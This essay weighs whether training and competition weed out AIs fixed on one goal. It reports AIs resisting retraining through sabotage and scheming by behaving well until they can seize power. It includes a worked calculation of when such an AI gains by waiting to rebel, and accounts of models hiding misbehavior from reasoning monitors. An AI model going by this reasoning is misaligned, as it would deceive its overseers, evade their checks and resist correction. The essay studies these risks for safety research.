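According to another argument, a wrapper mind could arise but would do badly while people decide which AIs to keep. The comparison is between a fanatic, which pushes one fixed goal as far as possible, and an easygoing AI, whose goals can change and which is satisfied with a good result.

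Suppose a shop owner asks an easygoing AI and a fanatical one what color to paint the storefront. The easygoing AI reads research for a few days and suggests light green. The fanatical AI runs simulations for a year and finds the ideal shade, which is 2% more appealing. Most owners would rather have the easygoing AI.

But the fanatic wastes a year only if its goal ignores what the shop loses by waiting. Say light green brings in an extra $100 a day, and the ideal shade would add another $20 a day. Waiting a year for the ideal shade would cost the shop $36,500, and the extra $20 a day would take five years to make that up. A fanatic whose goal was to maximize the shop's earnings would recommend light green this week.

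A fanatic that hopes to seize power also has to divide its effort between its job and its plot. This handicap may be small, because an AI in training usually can't seize power, so its best plan is to do the job well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which motives training favors, suggests that training may reward speed and so favor models that skip working out why good work serves their long-term goal. But a fanatic can also rely on quick habits most of the time, like the malaria doctor who reviews her genetics work only every three months.

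The same essay raises a more serious problem for the fanatic. If an AI never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other motives may fade until it wants reward for its own sake, like the doctor who can't bear to give up genetics.

Changes of plan are harder for a fixated AI to survive than for an easygoing one. Suppose a factory switches from red paint to blue and decides to retrain its AI. An easygoing AI would go along with this, but one that cares only about red paint stands to lose everything it wants, so it may try sabotage even if the attempt will almost certainly fail. When it fails, the factory will get rid of the AI.

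Drastic acts are risky for the same reason. An AI that quietly cuts a few corners may go unpunished, but one that injures a guard to make more paint will be taken off the job. The more harm it does, the more people will try to stop it, unless it does so much that nobody is left to try. Seizing power helps the AI only if it succeeds completely. An AI that learned purely by trial and error would probably never get that far, because its overseers would punish every smaller attempt.

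### Why a fanatic might behave well

An agent that can plan can predict punishment without experiencing it. Suppose a fanatical AI would have a 1% chance of taking over if it tried this year and a 20% chance if it tried in ten years, and its overseers will delete it if it fails. If it has a 50% chance of lasting ten years with its goal intact, waiting gives it a 10% chance of success, compared with 1% if it acts now. To achieve its goal, it should therefore obey for now and do excellent work.

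The AI should rebel this year only if its chance of lasting is below 5%. Overseers who often retrain or replace their AIs might therefore provoke some fixated ones into rebelling while they are still weak enough to be stopped.

But retraining might not change a fanatic that cooperates. If the paint fanatic makes blue paint from the first day, training has little to correct, and its desire for red paint may survive. An AI is *scheming* when it behaves well in this way to gain or keep influence for some further goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as scheming for animal welfare in some situations that involved animals, though it rarely schemed overall. Claude 3 Opus was not a fanatic, since it schemed for other values in other situations, but its behavior shows that a real model can scheme.

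*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that an AI that wants reward, an AI that wants power later and an AI with a patchwork of useful habits can all behave the same way in training. Training based only on behavior can't separate them. The argument that fixated AIs would be weeded out therefore applies mostly to impatient or clumsy ones.

### What punishment selects for

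Punishment can also make the remaining misbehavior harder to find. Suppose an AI has 100 habits, of which 80 are honest, 15 are careless cheats, and 5 are careful cheats. In each round of training, overseers catch and remove 90% of the careless cheats but only 10% of the careful ones.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest habits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Careless cheats | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
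| Careful cheats | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |

Cheating falls from 20% of habits to about 5%. But nearly all the cheating that remains is careful, and overseers who find almost none may think the problem is solved.

Cheating can also be an advantage. If overseers catch 10% of careful cheats each round and each one that escapes becomes 20% stronger, careful cheats grow by about 8% a round, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The overseers would have to catch more than one in six to make them shrink.

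Some evidence of this comes from real models. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite a 2025 experiment that penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough training, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes how, as AI gets more powerful, each round of catching and punishing it could produce an AI that is more patient or harder to catch.

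Penalties should still discourage open rebellion by AIs too weak to win, because actions like taking over a factory are hard to hide.

### When all the copies share one fate

Brennan and colleagues modeled mathematically how single-minded agents fare under selection. Their model follows a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and within a generation it rewards the same choice for every copy. Only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce.

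Suppose each successful copy leaves three new ones.

| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.50 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.82 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.58 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |

A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds. But if every copy does this, the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule instead, so it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The population grows fastest when the share of copies making each choice matches how often that choice is rewarded.

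The shared fate is fairly realistic, since a company may run a huge number of copies of one AI model and withdraw them all after a single scandal. But the copies in the population model can't predict what the environment will reward. A paperclip maximizer that knew when people were checking its conduct would follow the rule at those times and do the task at others. Its population would triple every generation and outgrow every population in the table. The copies that die out have a fixed plan, so the population model doesn't show what would happen to a flexible agent with a fixed final goal.

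In an environment that rewards only the task, by contrast, agents that always do the task thrive. Such an environment can also undo good habits. Brennan and colleagues studied an agent that learns by counting how often it has seen each action rewarded. If it starts with one imaginary reward for each action and then sees people reward the rule 100 times in a row, it will follow the rule 99% of the time. That falls to 90% after ten rounds of training that rewards only the task, and to 50% after 100 rounds.

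If people had rewarded the rule 1,000 times, it would take about 1,000 rounds to get down to half. Deeper habits therefore last longer, but occasional violations begin well before the habit is gone. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but don't claim that large language models learn the same way.

### Would an agent that valued intelligence win?

Competition between AIs could weed out narrow goals even if people didn't. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but predicts that it would lose to agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open. It follows the philosopher Nick Land in claiming that as agents get smarter, their goals shift toward making themselves more intelligent, a stronger claim than the obliqueness thesis, which holds only that their goals shift.

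The essay's main reason is that a narrow goal is hard to maintain. A paperclip maximizer has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It has to go on wanting paperclips even after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in its training. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, while competing with agents that don't have these problems.

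How much a fixated goal slows an AI's growth depends a lot on whether the AI can postpone pursuing it. Suppose a rival that cares only about its own capability reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. A patient paperclip maximizer also reinvests everything, but the effort of protecting its goal lowers its growth to 9.9%. An impatient one turns a tenth of its growth into paperclips each year, so it grows by 9%.

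| After | Rival's size compared with the patient one | Rival's size compared with the impatient one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 years | 2.5 times | About 9,300 times |

The patient maximizer would probably stay competitive for a century, because luck or a head start could easily matter more than a 10% difference in size over that period. Over thousands of years, even a tiny handicap could be decisive. The essay doesn't estimate how large the handicap would be, even though the argument depends heavily on it.

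Valuing intelligence for its own sake may also put an agent at a disadvantage, since it could spend a century on mathematics that never helps it compete. Selection favors whatever spreads, which isn't always the smartest option. One commenter on the essay said that ants do very well without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that easily copied themselves might beat a few brilliant ones. Another answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

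The essay also points to human history, in which evolution gave people drives for status and exploration that somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This is decent evidence that goals can broaden as intelligence grows. But the comparison is limited because people didn't choose their drives or design their descendants, as an AI might.

Harris (2026) developed a mathematical model of evolution among AIs that design their successors. He stresses that this self-design is strongly directed, while mutations in DNA are random. A paperclip maximizer could therefore try to make every successor want paperclips too. If it succeeded, competition would have less variation to act on, and a narrow goal could last much longer than it would in nature.

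### One early winner

Competition can weed out a narrow goal only while there are competitors. A paperclip maximizer might get far enough ahead to disable all its rivals and then keep its goal forever. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this "the real crux" and accepts that it could happen, but argues that even an AI without rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, so it would always have to stay intelligent.

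That is probably true, but it shows only that the winner would have to stay capable. A paperclip maximizer would have every reason to, because a breakdown would mean fewer paperclips. According to the essay, a mind clever enough to win would also probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. But it could notice this and not care. By the essay's own account, an AI can understand human morality without adopting it.

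The essay lists results that would count against its view. One is a narrow goal taking over before selection has time to work. Another is agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. The view would also be weaker if more capable models kept their exact training targets as their understanding changed, if self-modifying systems protected whatever goals they started with, or if reflection didn't unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.

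Little current evidence bears on most of these questions. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but the benchmark that scored it was outside that code, so the experiment couldn't show whether the system would have kept or changed a goal of its own.

The essay acknowledges that its argument, even if correct, doesn't imply a good outcome for people. An AI that valued only intelligence might want the world's electricity just as much as a paperclip maximizer would.

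### Useful without maximizing

A simpler reason fanatics might be rare is that customers may not want them. People want AI with goals because it saves them from planning every step. Grace argues that this doesn't require a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal. She describes a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It reliably produces a tidy house but would never look for strange new ways to get one.

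Grace's scale of how hard a system pursues its goal runs from a thermostat to a system that would renovate the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. No bounded agent can reach the far end. There are economic reasons both for and against building systems closer to it, because a system that pursues its goal harder can do more, but will also do more damage if its owner describes the goal badly. Grace points out that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who promotes the company's success in unexpected ways.

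She adds that companies will probably still choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for everyone, because some of the harm falls on other people. That prediction has held up fairly well since 2022. She described a possible economy in which most demand was for systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as text or pictures. Developers now sell agents that work toward a goal for days, so the market has moved toward the goal-directed end of her scale, although a persistent agent can still be far from a maximizer.

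What an AI refuses to do may also matter more than what it ultimately wants. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of what makes an AI's motives safe will be a motive to reject harmful actions, whatever their long-term results. An AI could want to make paperclips and still refuse to steal metal for them. It would make fewer paperclips than an AI that stole without consequences, but overseers would be more likely to keep using it.

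### How closely training resembles this selection

Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the strength of tendencies within one model, unlike a breeder, who chooses between whole animals. A motive can therefore fade while the model remains, or survive because training never tests it. Training also stops well short of finding the most rewarded behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that current models still act a lot like the text predictors they began as, and that many never discover tricks that would have earned more reward.

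Developers do something closer to breeding when they test a finished model and decide whether to release it. One kind of test offers a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose only goal is reward should accept, which would reveal that goal. A schemer whose goal is to influence the world after its release should refuse, so this test could remove the less dangerous model and keep the more dangerous one. But developers can also read a model's reasoning or examine its internal workings, and a schemer may make mistakes.

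So far, the misbehavior of current models doesn't look much like fanaticism. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), it is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like an attempt to do well in training and tests. This fits the studies that found reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, though vigji didn't find it in Olmo 3. We would expect such behavior if training favored whatever scores well, and it shows no sign of a long-term goal like making paperclips.

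Developers can also select for good conduct directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness improved their behavior in a broad range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one small open model after only 100 training steps. The model also improved on subjects outside the training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

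Weeding out bad agents also takes time, and they can do a lot of harm first. OpenAI's agents worked on their attack for days during the cybersecurity test in July. If each new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models before release, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one dangerous model in 100 new models is released. If that model makes a clumsy attempt to take power, its owners can shut it down and learn from the mistake, but they may not be able to if it waits until it can win.
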